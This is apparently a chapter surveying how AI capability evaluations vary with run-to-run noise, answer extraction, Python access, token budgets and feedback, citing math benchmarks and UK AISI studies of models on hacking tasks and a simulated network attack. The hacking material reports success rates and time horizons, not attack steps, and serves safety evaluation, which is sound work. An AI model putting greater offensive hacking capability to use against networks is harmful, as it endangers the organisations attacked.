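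In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since independent successes on 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Moving a model to different hardware shifted its AIME score by as much as eight points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs.

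Ten runs of each prompt would still miss a small effect. Suppose p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving a given problem, averages 0.15 across 30 problems. With R runs of each prompt, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.15 / (30 × R)). That is 3.5 points with eight runs and one point with 100. Measured scores vary by roughly similar amounts. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three repeats of an eight-run average on AIME 2024 gave Qwen3-1.7B scores of 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5%. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs with the same prompt can give quite different results.

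### Reading the answer and changing the question

A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's reply, and it can miss that answer even when the mathematics is right. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same Qwen2.5 7B solutions in two ways. The model scored 3.0% when the program looked for the answer after four hash signs, the format of the GSM8K examples. It scored 86.9% when they asked it to restate its answer as a single number and scored that number.

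The prompt in that test had only one example, so the model rarely copied the format. With 16 examples, the rule gave 81.1%, while the more reliable method gave 84.5%, slightly lower than its score with one example. An evaluator relying on the rule might have concluded that the examples had taught the model mathematics. With one example, a plain instruction about the answer format raised the rule's score to 83.3%.

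Extraction errors can also reverse a comparison between prompts. An early draft of Kurtulush's paper reported that written steps greatly harmed performance on two multiple-choice tests. The program had taken the first capital letter from A to D in each reply, so when a model discussed the options in order, the program recorded A. With a corrected program, written steps raised scores by 0 to 4.6 points. ReasonBENCH found that correcting prompts and answer extraction changed the average score but didn't reduce the variation between runs, so evaluators need to address both the errors and the variation.

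Rewording a question usually has a small effect if the mathematics stays the same. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 grade-school problems before and after changing the names and numbers in them. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. That implies about 18 new failures and five new successes. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the small drop is probably real.

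Adding or removing information changes scores much more. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that irrelevant sentences containing numbers cut accuracy by as much as 51.55%. When the researchers deleted the question and left only the facts, OpenAI's o3 still gave the expected answer 35.18% of the time, compared with 97.41% for the full problems. They suspect memorisation, but o3 may instead have inferred the missing question, since many word problems have an obvious one.

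Irrelevant sentences change the task, as the hints in the hacking tests do, so the points lost when they are added are not an elicitation gap. Irrelevant sentences can still affect which prompt works best. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a test in several languages, eight worked examples raised GPT-OSS 20B's score by 0.8 points on the original problems but by more than five points on versions with irrelevant context. The researchers ran the full comparison only on this model because the others often did worse with examples.

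## What does access to a Python interpreter change in mathematics scores?

A Python interpreter can change a recent model's mathematics score by fifty points, while rewording the prompt usually changes it by a point or two. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 329 problems with and without Python. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 18.5% without it and 70.5% with it. The effect varied a lot between models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse with Python.

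### Running code in the middle of a solution

Researchers call this method tool-integrated reasoning. As in a FrontierMath run with Python, the model pauses to write code, the scaffold runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and the model reads the output or error message and continues.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, describe each point in this loop by three things: the problem x, the conversation so far H, and the sandbox's memory E. If the model writes code a and the sandbox returns output o, the next state is

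(x, H ⊕ a ⊕ o, E′),

where ⊕ means adding text to the end and E′ is the memory after the code has run. In their sandbox, variables persist between calls. In Pati's, every call starts afresh.

The model also has to decide which steps to hand to the interpreter. In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions that used code for large powers, matrices and systems of equations but kept elementary arithmetic in words. In the later stage of training, runs on complex problems averaged about 27 interpreter calls.

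A small counting problem shows what the code can replace. A row has 12 lamps, each on or off. How many patterns have no two neighbouring lamps on?

Solving this by hand takes an idea. Let a(n) be the number of valid patterns for n lamps. If the last lamp is off, the first n − 1 lamps can form any valid pattern. If the last lamp is on, the one before it must be off, and the first n − 2 lamps can form any valid pattern. So

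a(n) = a(n − 1) + a(n − 2).

One lamp allows 2 patterns and two lamps allow 3, so the sequence runs 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144, 233, 377. The answer is 377.

Enumeration takes no idea at all. Twelve lamps have only 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, and one line of Python can write each as a string of zeros and ones and count the strings that don't contain "11":

`sum('11' not in format(i, '012b') for i in range(4096))`

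This also gives 377. But 60 lamps have about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ patterns, and a program that checked a billion per second would need 36 years. The formula still gives the answer, 4,052,739,537,881, after 58 additions. A model could also enumerate a few short rows, notice that each count is the sum of the previous two, and assume that this continues. It would then get the right answer without showing why the rule holds.

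A model can also carry a reasoning mistake into its code. Cheng and colleagues describe a run in which Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Thinking had to count arrangements, treating those that match under rotation or reflection as the same. The method averages a set of counts, one for each symmetry. The model first worked in words and got 2,420/32 = 75.625, which can't be right because the answer must be a whole number. It then called Python once, with the same wrong assumptions written into the code, and whole-number division dropped the fraction to give 75. A version that Cheng's team had trained to use code throughout a solution computed the pieces separately and got the correct answer, 88.

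### Twelve models on the same 329 problems

Pati and colleagues generated their problems from 39 templates, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, or colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The model must either give a solution or report that none exists. A solver had already determined whether each problem had a solution. To check a proposed solution, the software adds it to the problem's constraints and runs the solver again, so any valid solution counts.

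In the Python condition, the sandbox also contained general-purpose solvers for logic and constraint problems. Models could use up to eight rounds of tool calls, and each call could run for up to a minute. Every model attempted every problem once per condition.

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Rank without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 1 → 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 2 → 5 |
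| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 3 → 3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | 4 → 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 5 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 6= → 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | 6= → 10= |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | 8 → 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | 9 → 10= |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 10 → 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 11 → 4 |
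| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | 12 → 12 |

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 rank in the same order with a Python interpreter as without one, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 48 points to 10. The paper's headline gain of 28 points is the average for six frontier models. The average gain across all twelve models is about 20 points.

Some of the rank changes could be luck. Opus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 15 problems with Python, and Grok beat Qwen by one. The swap between Opus and Grok is much less likely to be luck, because Grok led by 51 problems without Python and Opus led by 36 with it.

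Most of Grok's early lead came from problems with no solution, which a model can get right by answering "none exists" without proof. Without Python, Grok got 93% of these right and Opus got 38%. But Grok also wrongly answered that no solution existed for at least 90 of the 228 problems that had one. On those 228 problems, Grok scored 43% and Opus 45% without Python, while Grok scored 56% and Opus 73% with it.

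Llama's score rose by 23 points with Python, mostly because it reported "no solution" much more often. It solved only 4% of the problems that had solutions, up from 1% without Python. A program that always answered "no solution" would score 30.7%, about the same as Llama with Python.

### What else changed along with Python

Sonnet's 52-point gain from Python is measured against a weak baseline. Pati and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok and several others at high reasoning effort, and allowed Opus 8,000 tokens of reasoning, but gave Sonnet none. Without Python, Sonnet was right 72% of the time about whether a solution existed, but it usually couldn't produce a valid one. They conclude that tools can partly substitute for reasoning. That seems right, but they didn't run Sonnet with reasoning switched on, so we don't know how much Python would add to its best score without tools.

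The limit on text, which Pati and colleagues set at 16,384 tokens, matters more for the stronger models. Without Python, Opus hit the limit on 128 problems and GPT-5.5 hit it on 55. With Python, they hit it on four and ten, because a short program replaced pages of written search. If Opus had solved every problem on which it hit the limit, it would have scored 81.5% without Python, higher than its score with it. That assumption is extreme, since those problems were probably among the harder ones, but a larger limit might have produced much of the same gain without Python.

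The token limit doesn't seem to have applied equally to all models. Without Python, Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 51,783 tokens per problem, more than three times the stated maximum, yet hit the limit only once. Grok averaged about 21,000 and also hit it only once. These two models may have ranked higher without Python partly because they had more room to reason.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70 more problems with Python than without it, but the format of its answers could explain much of the difference. Without Python, the scoring program couldn't read 56 of its replies. There were no such failures with Python, where the model had a separate function for submitting answers. Some of the 70 may be problems that Gemini had also solved without Python but answered in the wrong format.

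The strongest evidence that Python itself helped comes from Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which solved 171 and 123 more problems with it, respectively. Both models rarely hit the length limit or wrote unreadable replies, with or without Python, and their failures without it were mostly wrong answers.

The number of tool rounds also affects the result. Pati and colleagues recalculated the scores, giving credit only to runs that had finished within four rounds. Sonnet's score fell from 70.5% to 33.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 72.9% to 50.2% and GPT-5.5's from 80.9% to 63.2%. The recalculated Gemini and GPT scores are lower than the same models' scores without Python. However, nobody had told the models how many rounds they had. A model told it had only four would probably explore less and submit sooner, so these figures are lower bounds on scores under a four-round limit.

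GPT-5.5 came first only because the evaluators accepted unsubmitted answers. It ended 88 of its runs without calling the submission function. The software then searched its final reply for an answer, and found a correct one in 67 of those runs. If the evaluators had counted all models' unsubmitted answers as wrong, Opus would have come first, Gemini 3.1 Pro second and GPT-5.5 third.

With Python, the cost per problem fell from $0.28 to $0.15 for GPT-5.5 and from $0.43 to $0.21 for Opus, but rose from $0.07 to $0.17 for Sonnet, which wrote little without it.

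### AIME 2025 and the ceiling

The best-known comparison, which is older and much less informative, comes from OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*. With Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 and o3 scored 98.4%, both on single attempts. Without tools, o4-mini scored 92.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier and warned against comparing these results with those of models without tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*, OpenAI described o4-mini's score as approaching saturation.

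Python removed more than nine-tenths of o4-mini's errors, but the model made so few without it that its score could rise by only seven points. Once a model scores 99.5%, the test can measure almost no further benefit from a better tool or better use of the same one. Scores near the maximum also hide differences between models. Cheng and colleagues trained two models to use Python, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. With Python, they scored 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025, a difference of 2.5 points. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems, the difference was 11.2 points.

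Harder tests still show what Python adds. These are the 30-billion-parameter model's scores in the two conditions, with eight runs per problem:

| Test | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% |

APEX 2025 is a small set of olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero, so the gain there comes from very few problems.

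### When offering Python lowers the score

The same paper shows that giving a model access to Python doesn't necessarily raise its score. Before the extra training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 66.0% on BeyondAIME without tools and 58.0% with Python available, although it almost never used Python. The 4-billion-parameter version fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, averaging 0.07 Python calls per run.

Each score with tools came from 400 runs. If the score without tools did too, the difference between them has a standard error of at most 3.5 points. The smaller model's loss could be due to chance, but the larger model's probably isn't. The larger model hardly used the tool, so the likely cause is the change to the prompt, perhaps because the tool's description disrupts the way the model learned to reason without one. Something similar may have happened on the easier version of MathConstraint, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro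 fell from 82.7% to 71.8% with Python.

Other models call Python when they don't need it. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models GSM8K, the grade-school test, eight times without tools. They classed a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least half of the attempts. When offered Python, the models averaged 0.93 calls per simple problem. Six models from major developers called Python almost as often on simple problems (0.53 calls on average) as on the rest (0.58).

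For those six models, Python lowered average accuracy on the simple problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on the rest from 16.4% to 46.0%. Both changes are probably exaggerated, because Zeng and colleagues used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to set the baseline. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem, luck decides which group the problem falls into. The model will have solved it in an average of 61% of the eight attempts if it lands in the simple group, and 31% if it lands in the other. If the model were run again with nothing changed, both figures would move towards 50%.

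This can't explain the largest losses on simple problems, such as Gemini 3's fall from 98.0% to 86.5%. The tool calls may not explain them either. GLM-4.6 lost five points while making only 0.09 calls per problem, so at most 9% of its answers involved a call. For the calls to explain the whole loss, more than half of those answers would have had to change from right to wrong. As with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, some of the loss may have come from simply having a tool available.

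Zeng and colleagues trace overuse partly to training. They reason that a model should call a tool only if

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without) > (λ/R) × (extra cost of the call),

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training puts on cost. Training that rewards only correct answers sets λ to zero, so even a tiny expected benefit justifies a call. When the team subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 5.1 calls per problem to 1.7 and lost about one point of accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 2.8 to 1.1 with about the same accuracy. Most of the calls had evidently added very little.

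### Computation in place of argument

Python may make solutions less convincing even when it leads to more correct answers. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) compiled PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged code useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems and examined the reasoning behind the correct answers.

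One measure was the share of steps in a reference solution that were missing from the model's solution. For another, GPT-5 compared solutions that the same model had written with and without Python and chose the one with fewer errors.

| Model | Correct answers, without → with Python | Missing steps, without → with Python | Judge preferred the Python solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% |
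| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% |

On average, accuracy rose by 5.5 points and the share of missing steps rose by 2.6. A separate model that marks individual steps gave the Python solutions an average of 71.1, compared with 76.7 for solutions written without Python. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the problem tool-induced myopia, in which the model searches numerically or checks cases instead of deriving the result. For example, a model might enumerate a few short rows of lamps and assume that the pattern continues.

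The paper's claim that reasoning consistently gets worse is too strong. The judge preferred the Python solutions for Opus 4 and, very slightly, for o4-mini, the two models whose accuracy improved most. The missing-steps measure also treats a valid solution as incomplete if it takes a different route from the reference solution. It covers only correct answers, so the figure with Python includes problems that the model could solve only with Python. If the reference solutions to those problems are longer, more steps will be missing even if the model reasons as well as before.

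Solutions with more tool calls tended to do worse on these measures, but harder problems probably lead to more calls, so the calls may not be the cause. The most direct evidence comes from the team's reading of ten suspicious solutions from each model, all with correct answers but poor marks on the other measures. The team found computation in place of argument in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the behaviour exists, but the percentage is weak evidence of how common it is because the team chose the worst cases.

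The team changed the prompt to tell GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as helpful hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions to the ordinary Python solutions in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Evaluators may therefore need different prompts depending on whether they want the highest score or the best arguments.

### Is a score with Python still a mathematics score?

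How much a Python interpreter changes scores depends heavily on the problems. With 12 lamps, a model can use Python to skip the idea the problem was meant to test. With 60, the model still has to find the formula, or at least guess it, and Python only does the additions. When models have an interpreter, a benchmark of problems like the 12-lamp version mostly measures programming, while a benchmark of problems like the 60-lamp version still tests much of the mathematics.

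One argument for testing without tools is that human contestants sit the AIME without a computer, so a model's score with Python isn't comparable with theirs. In MathConstraint, the sandbox even contains programs built to search for solutions. Pati and colleagues accept that their Python condition measures a different ability, turning constraints stated in words into a working program within a limited number of rounds. A model can have this ability and still be poor at finding proofs. PyMath also gives some reason to think that Python makes a model's arguments worse even when its answers are right.

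But a test without tools doesn't isolate mathematical insight either, because it also measures whether the model can do long calculations without mistakes and finish within the length limit, which Opus often failed to do. Training can distort the result too. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on solutions that used Python, its score on BeyondAIME without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model still wrote programs, invented their output and often reached the length limit. Its low score reflects a habit learned in training, and probably not a loss of mathematical knowledge. Adding text-only solutions to the training data brought the score back up to 49.0%.

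Code doesn't always replace reasoning. Cheng and colleagues had a language model label the purpose of the code in their larger model's successful solutions. The code was more often for exploration, such as working out small cases to find a pattern, than for exact arithmetic. Mathematicians also use computers this way. Python can't correct for a problem that the model has set up wrongly, as in the run that rounded 75.625 down to 75.

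For capability elicitation, the score with Python is usually more relevant than the score without it. Anyone who can run a capable model can also give it an interpreter, so a test without one leaves out an obvious way to improve the result. The score with Python better predicts performance on work such as scheduling, numerical modelling or searching for an example, where the user needs a correct answer and can check it. It predicts performance less reliably on work where the user needs the argument itself.

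Scores with and without Python are also poor substitutes for each other. Across the twelve models in MathConstraint, their correlation is 0.54, so one accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other. Unequal reasoning settings and text limits probably weaken this relationship. Both scores are based only on final answers, and none of these experiments compares either one with the quality of a model's proofs. The score without Python may still be the better guide to how well a model writes proofs, because it rewards reasoning that the model can carry through in words.

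## How do compute budgets, repeated attempts and feedback change both kinds of score?

Raising only the token limit can increase a model's score by ten percentage points or more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models gained an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath when the limit on each run rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On a set of hacking tasks, the scores of all ten models in the study were still rising when the runs ended at 50 million tokens.

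### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. McFadyen and colleagues added AISI's existing results from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Token limit per run |
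|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 30 million |
| AISI's CTF tasks | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 50 million |
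| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

These token limits count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its conversation at every step. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps used about 16 million tokens, or an average of 64,000 per step.

In the main experiment, all six models used the same simple ReAct scaffold at high reasoning effort. Two features of the scaffold, context compaction and resubmission, helped them use a large budget. With context compaction, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier turns when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. With resubmission, the scaffold prompted the model after each answer to refine it or try something quite different, up to 999 times. Another model compared the submissions and ended the run if three or more in a row were equivalent.

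Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. Without feedback, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved each answer. With oracle feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned. The hacking tests had only one condition, which was close to oracle feedback.

### Reading a success curve

A success curve gives the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens. For run i, let s_i be 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let κ_i be the number of tokens it had used when it first did so. Then

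S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve y(t) is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. A single set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget, because evaluators can count any later success as a failure. The scores at small budgets may be a little too low, since a model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked faster.

If the curve is still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably have given a higher score. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

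g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Suppose 60% of a model's runs have succeeded by 25 million tokens and 63% by 50 million. Then g = 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The study treats a curve as flat if g is below 1.

A slope of g = 1 is a low threshold for calling a curve "still rising". Each model has 355 runs on the hacking tasks, five at each of 71 tasks. One success in the second half of the budget adds 0.28 points and gives g = 0.94, just under the threshold, and two give g = 1.9. On FrontierMath, where a model has only 60 runs per condition, one late success gives g = 5.5. A slope above 1 is therefore weak evidence for any single model, but more convincing when all ten models have one.

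### What larger budgets added

On FrontierMath, scores rose by an average of 11.7 ± 11.0 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The study used only the 12 public problems, so the gain amounts to about 1.4 problems. The ± 11.0 seems to be the spread across the six models, in which case some gained almost nothing and others more than 20 points. The scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while those of the newer models mostly kept rising. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of these problems in training. This could raise their scores overall, but it less naturally explains successes that came only after a million tokens of work.

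AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, reports a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. This is presumably a relative increase, since the paper's average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were both about 12 points.

The gains on other benchmarks are hard to compare because the starting budgets differ. McFadyen and colleagues start from the largest budget that other evaluators typically use, and conclude that there is little left to gain on TerminalBench, where scores rose by only 1.3 points. But the token budget there grew by only about 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million, so the gain per tenfold increase is roughly 9 points, not far below FrontierMath's 11.7. On the same measure, the gain was about 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro and almost nothing on HealthBench.

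The clearest evidence of late successes in hacking comes from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports on an earlier study with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Some of those late solves may be luck, because another set of runs might have solved the same tasks sooner. AISI says the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates.

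The same study found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, going from 2 million to 4 million tokens would add as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, but would take 2 million extra tokens instead of 25 million.

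A model's score can level off as its token budget grows, either because the model can't get any further or because little of the task is left. On The Last Ones, the network attack, three of five models were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and its Mythos Preview at a high one.

Newer models gained from large budgets mainly by solving more tasks and solving them in more of their runs. On four of the six benchmarks, including the hacking tasks, they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, but FrontierMath showed no clear reduction. AISI notes that newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

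### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all in one run or divide them equally among ten. If a problem takes at least 2 million tokens to solve, only the single long run could solve it. If success instead depends on an early idea that the model has in 20% of its runs, ten short runs have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one success. In a single long run, a model that starts with a bad idea has to notice this and start again.

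McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by recalculating their results at equal total budgets. The figures for ten runs are pass@10.

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath equals a third of one problem, so these results give almost no reason to prefer either method there. Ten runs scored higher only when the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens. Below that, one long run did better on average. The three newest models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored lower with ten runs even at the full budget, apparently because they made good use of a long run.

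Splitting the budget helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the models had no tools and an answer takes relatively little work. But the gain is only useful if somebody can pick out the correct answer from the ten.

The study doesn't repeat this comparison for hacking, but The Last Ones provides a clear example. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens, so dividing 100 million tokens evenly among ten runs would have produced no complete attacks.

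*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found more support for separate runs. It tested coding agents on contests that score programs on how good their solutions are, and rated each agent's best submission at each budget. After the first few context compactions, the agents improved no faster than independent attempts would have, so running more attempts in parallel worked better at larger budgets. Expert human contestants, by contrast, kept improving at an increasing rate. The results may differ from those on FrontierMath largely because a new run in these contests can quickly earn a reasonable score, whereas a FrontierMath run earns nothing until it has the exact answer.

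Repeated attempts also have limits in mathematics. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined 32 runs of GPT-5 and ruled out a large reserve of problems that GPT-5 would solve given 100 more attempts. Thirty-two runs are a fairly good test of this. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 runs, though that falls to 28% for a problem it solves 1% of the time. Epoch AI also pooled these runs with many others from several models and set-ups, and estimated that even the combined share of problems solved by the models of the time would level off below 70%.

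### When does feedback help?

Letting the model submit more than one answer raised scores on every benchmark in AISI's main experiment. The table shows the rise in percentage points from the first submission to the highest level reached.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
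| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |

Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The large effect on the exam makes sense because the models had no tools for checking their answers. Suppose a model has three candidate answers and estimates that they have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being right. Without feedback, it will probably submit the first and keep it. With feedback, it can try the second if the first is wrong, and then the third. If its estimates are accurate, it will always succeed within three submissions.

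Feedback adds less when the model can test an answer itself, because that test may already have shown that the answer is wrong. It also adds little when the model has no other approach to try. Running out of approaches seems common on FrontierMath, where models achieved 90% of the gain within three submissions. Even with oracle feedback, 30% of runs ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and only 5% used up the 10 million tokens. A larger budget would therefore have changed few of these runs unless the scaffold also pushed the model harder towards new approaches.

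Oracle feedback can let a model guess its way to correct answers on part of a test. AISI removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such feedback is most realistic where a real user could also check the answer, for example by running code or checking a formal proof. A user can usually check a captured flag, but not a numerical answer given without proof.

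Even without feedback, a run earned credit if any submission was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The scores in the main experiment therefore measure whether a model ever submitted the right answer, and a user who receives only its final answer should expect a somewhat lower success rate.

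### How budgets change the measured rate of progress

Token limits also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI tracks progress in hacking with an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimates it by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which that chance is 80%.

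A fixed token limit mostly prevents successes on the longest tasks. AISI compared how long tasks take humans with the fewest tokens any observed agent had needed to complete them, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. This minimum was generally higher for tasks that take humans longer. A limit that is ample for a ten-minute task can therefore be too low for a ten-hour task.

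Increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. If the tokens a task needs were proportional to the time a human needs for it, and nothing else limited the models, a 20-fold increase in budget would raise the horizon 20-fold. The best models' horizon rose only sevenfold, which suggests that budget was one of several limits.

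The 14-hour figure is quite uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, so the estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. The May post also says that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. Within that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the suite can't show much benefit from a larger budget on long tasks for these two models.

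Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a larger token budget makes the trend across release dates steeper. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

If horizons double every 4.7 months under the small limit, which is AISI's estimate for late 2024 to February 2026, they would grow about sixfold in a year. With a trend 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year. This comparison is only illustrative, because the 4.7 months and the 60% come from different sets of models.

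AISI kept the small limit to compare models over time, and said that this understated what the models could do. The small-budget trend describes progress in what models can do with little compute. The steeper trend is more relevant for a well-funded attacker, although it is less certain because there are few long tasks.

### What a success costs

Someone paying for these runs may care more about the cost of each success than about the highest possible score. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

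A made-up example shows how this changes with the limit. An agent makes ten attempts at a hard task, and tokens cost $1 per million. Four attempts would succeed, after 6, 8, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the other six would fail however many tokens they used.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | $50 | – |
| 7 million | 1 | $69 | $69 |
| 15 million | 3 | $131 | $44 |
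| 50 million | 4 | $366 | $92 |

At first, a higher limit lowers the cost per success because more runs have time to finish. Further increases eventually raise the cost because most of the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in their data on difficult tasks.

AISI suggests that evaluators can use the dip to choose a budget without using more tokens than necessary. That works for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be a poor choice for elicitation. In the example, the limit at the dip, 15 million tokens, misses the fourth success. If that were the only success on a particularly dangerous task, an evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the model couldn't do it.

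Individual runs are still fairly cheap, and the expense comes from repeating them over many tasks and models. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs, which allowed 1,000 steps, cost from under $1 to about $20, with a few tasks approaching $100.

### Why did extra money rescue so few runs in Reveree?

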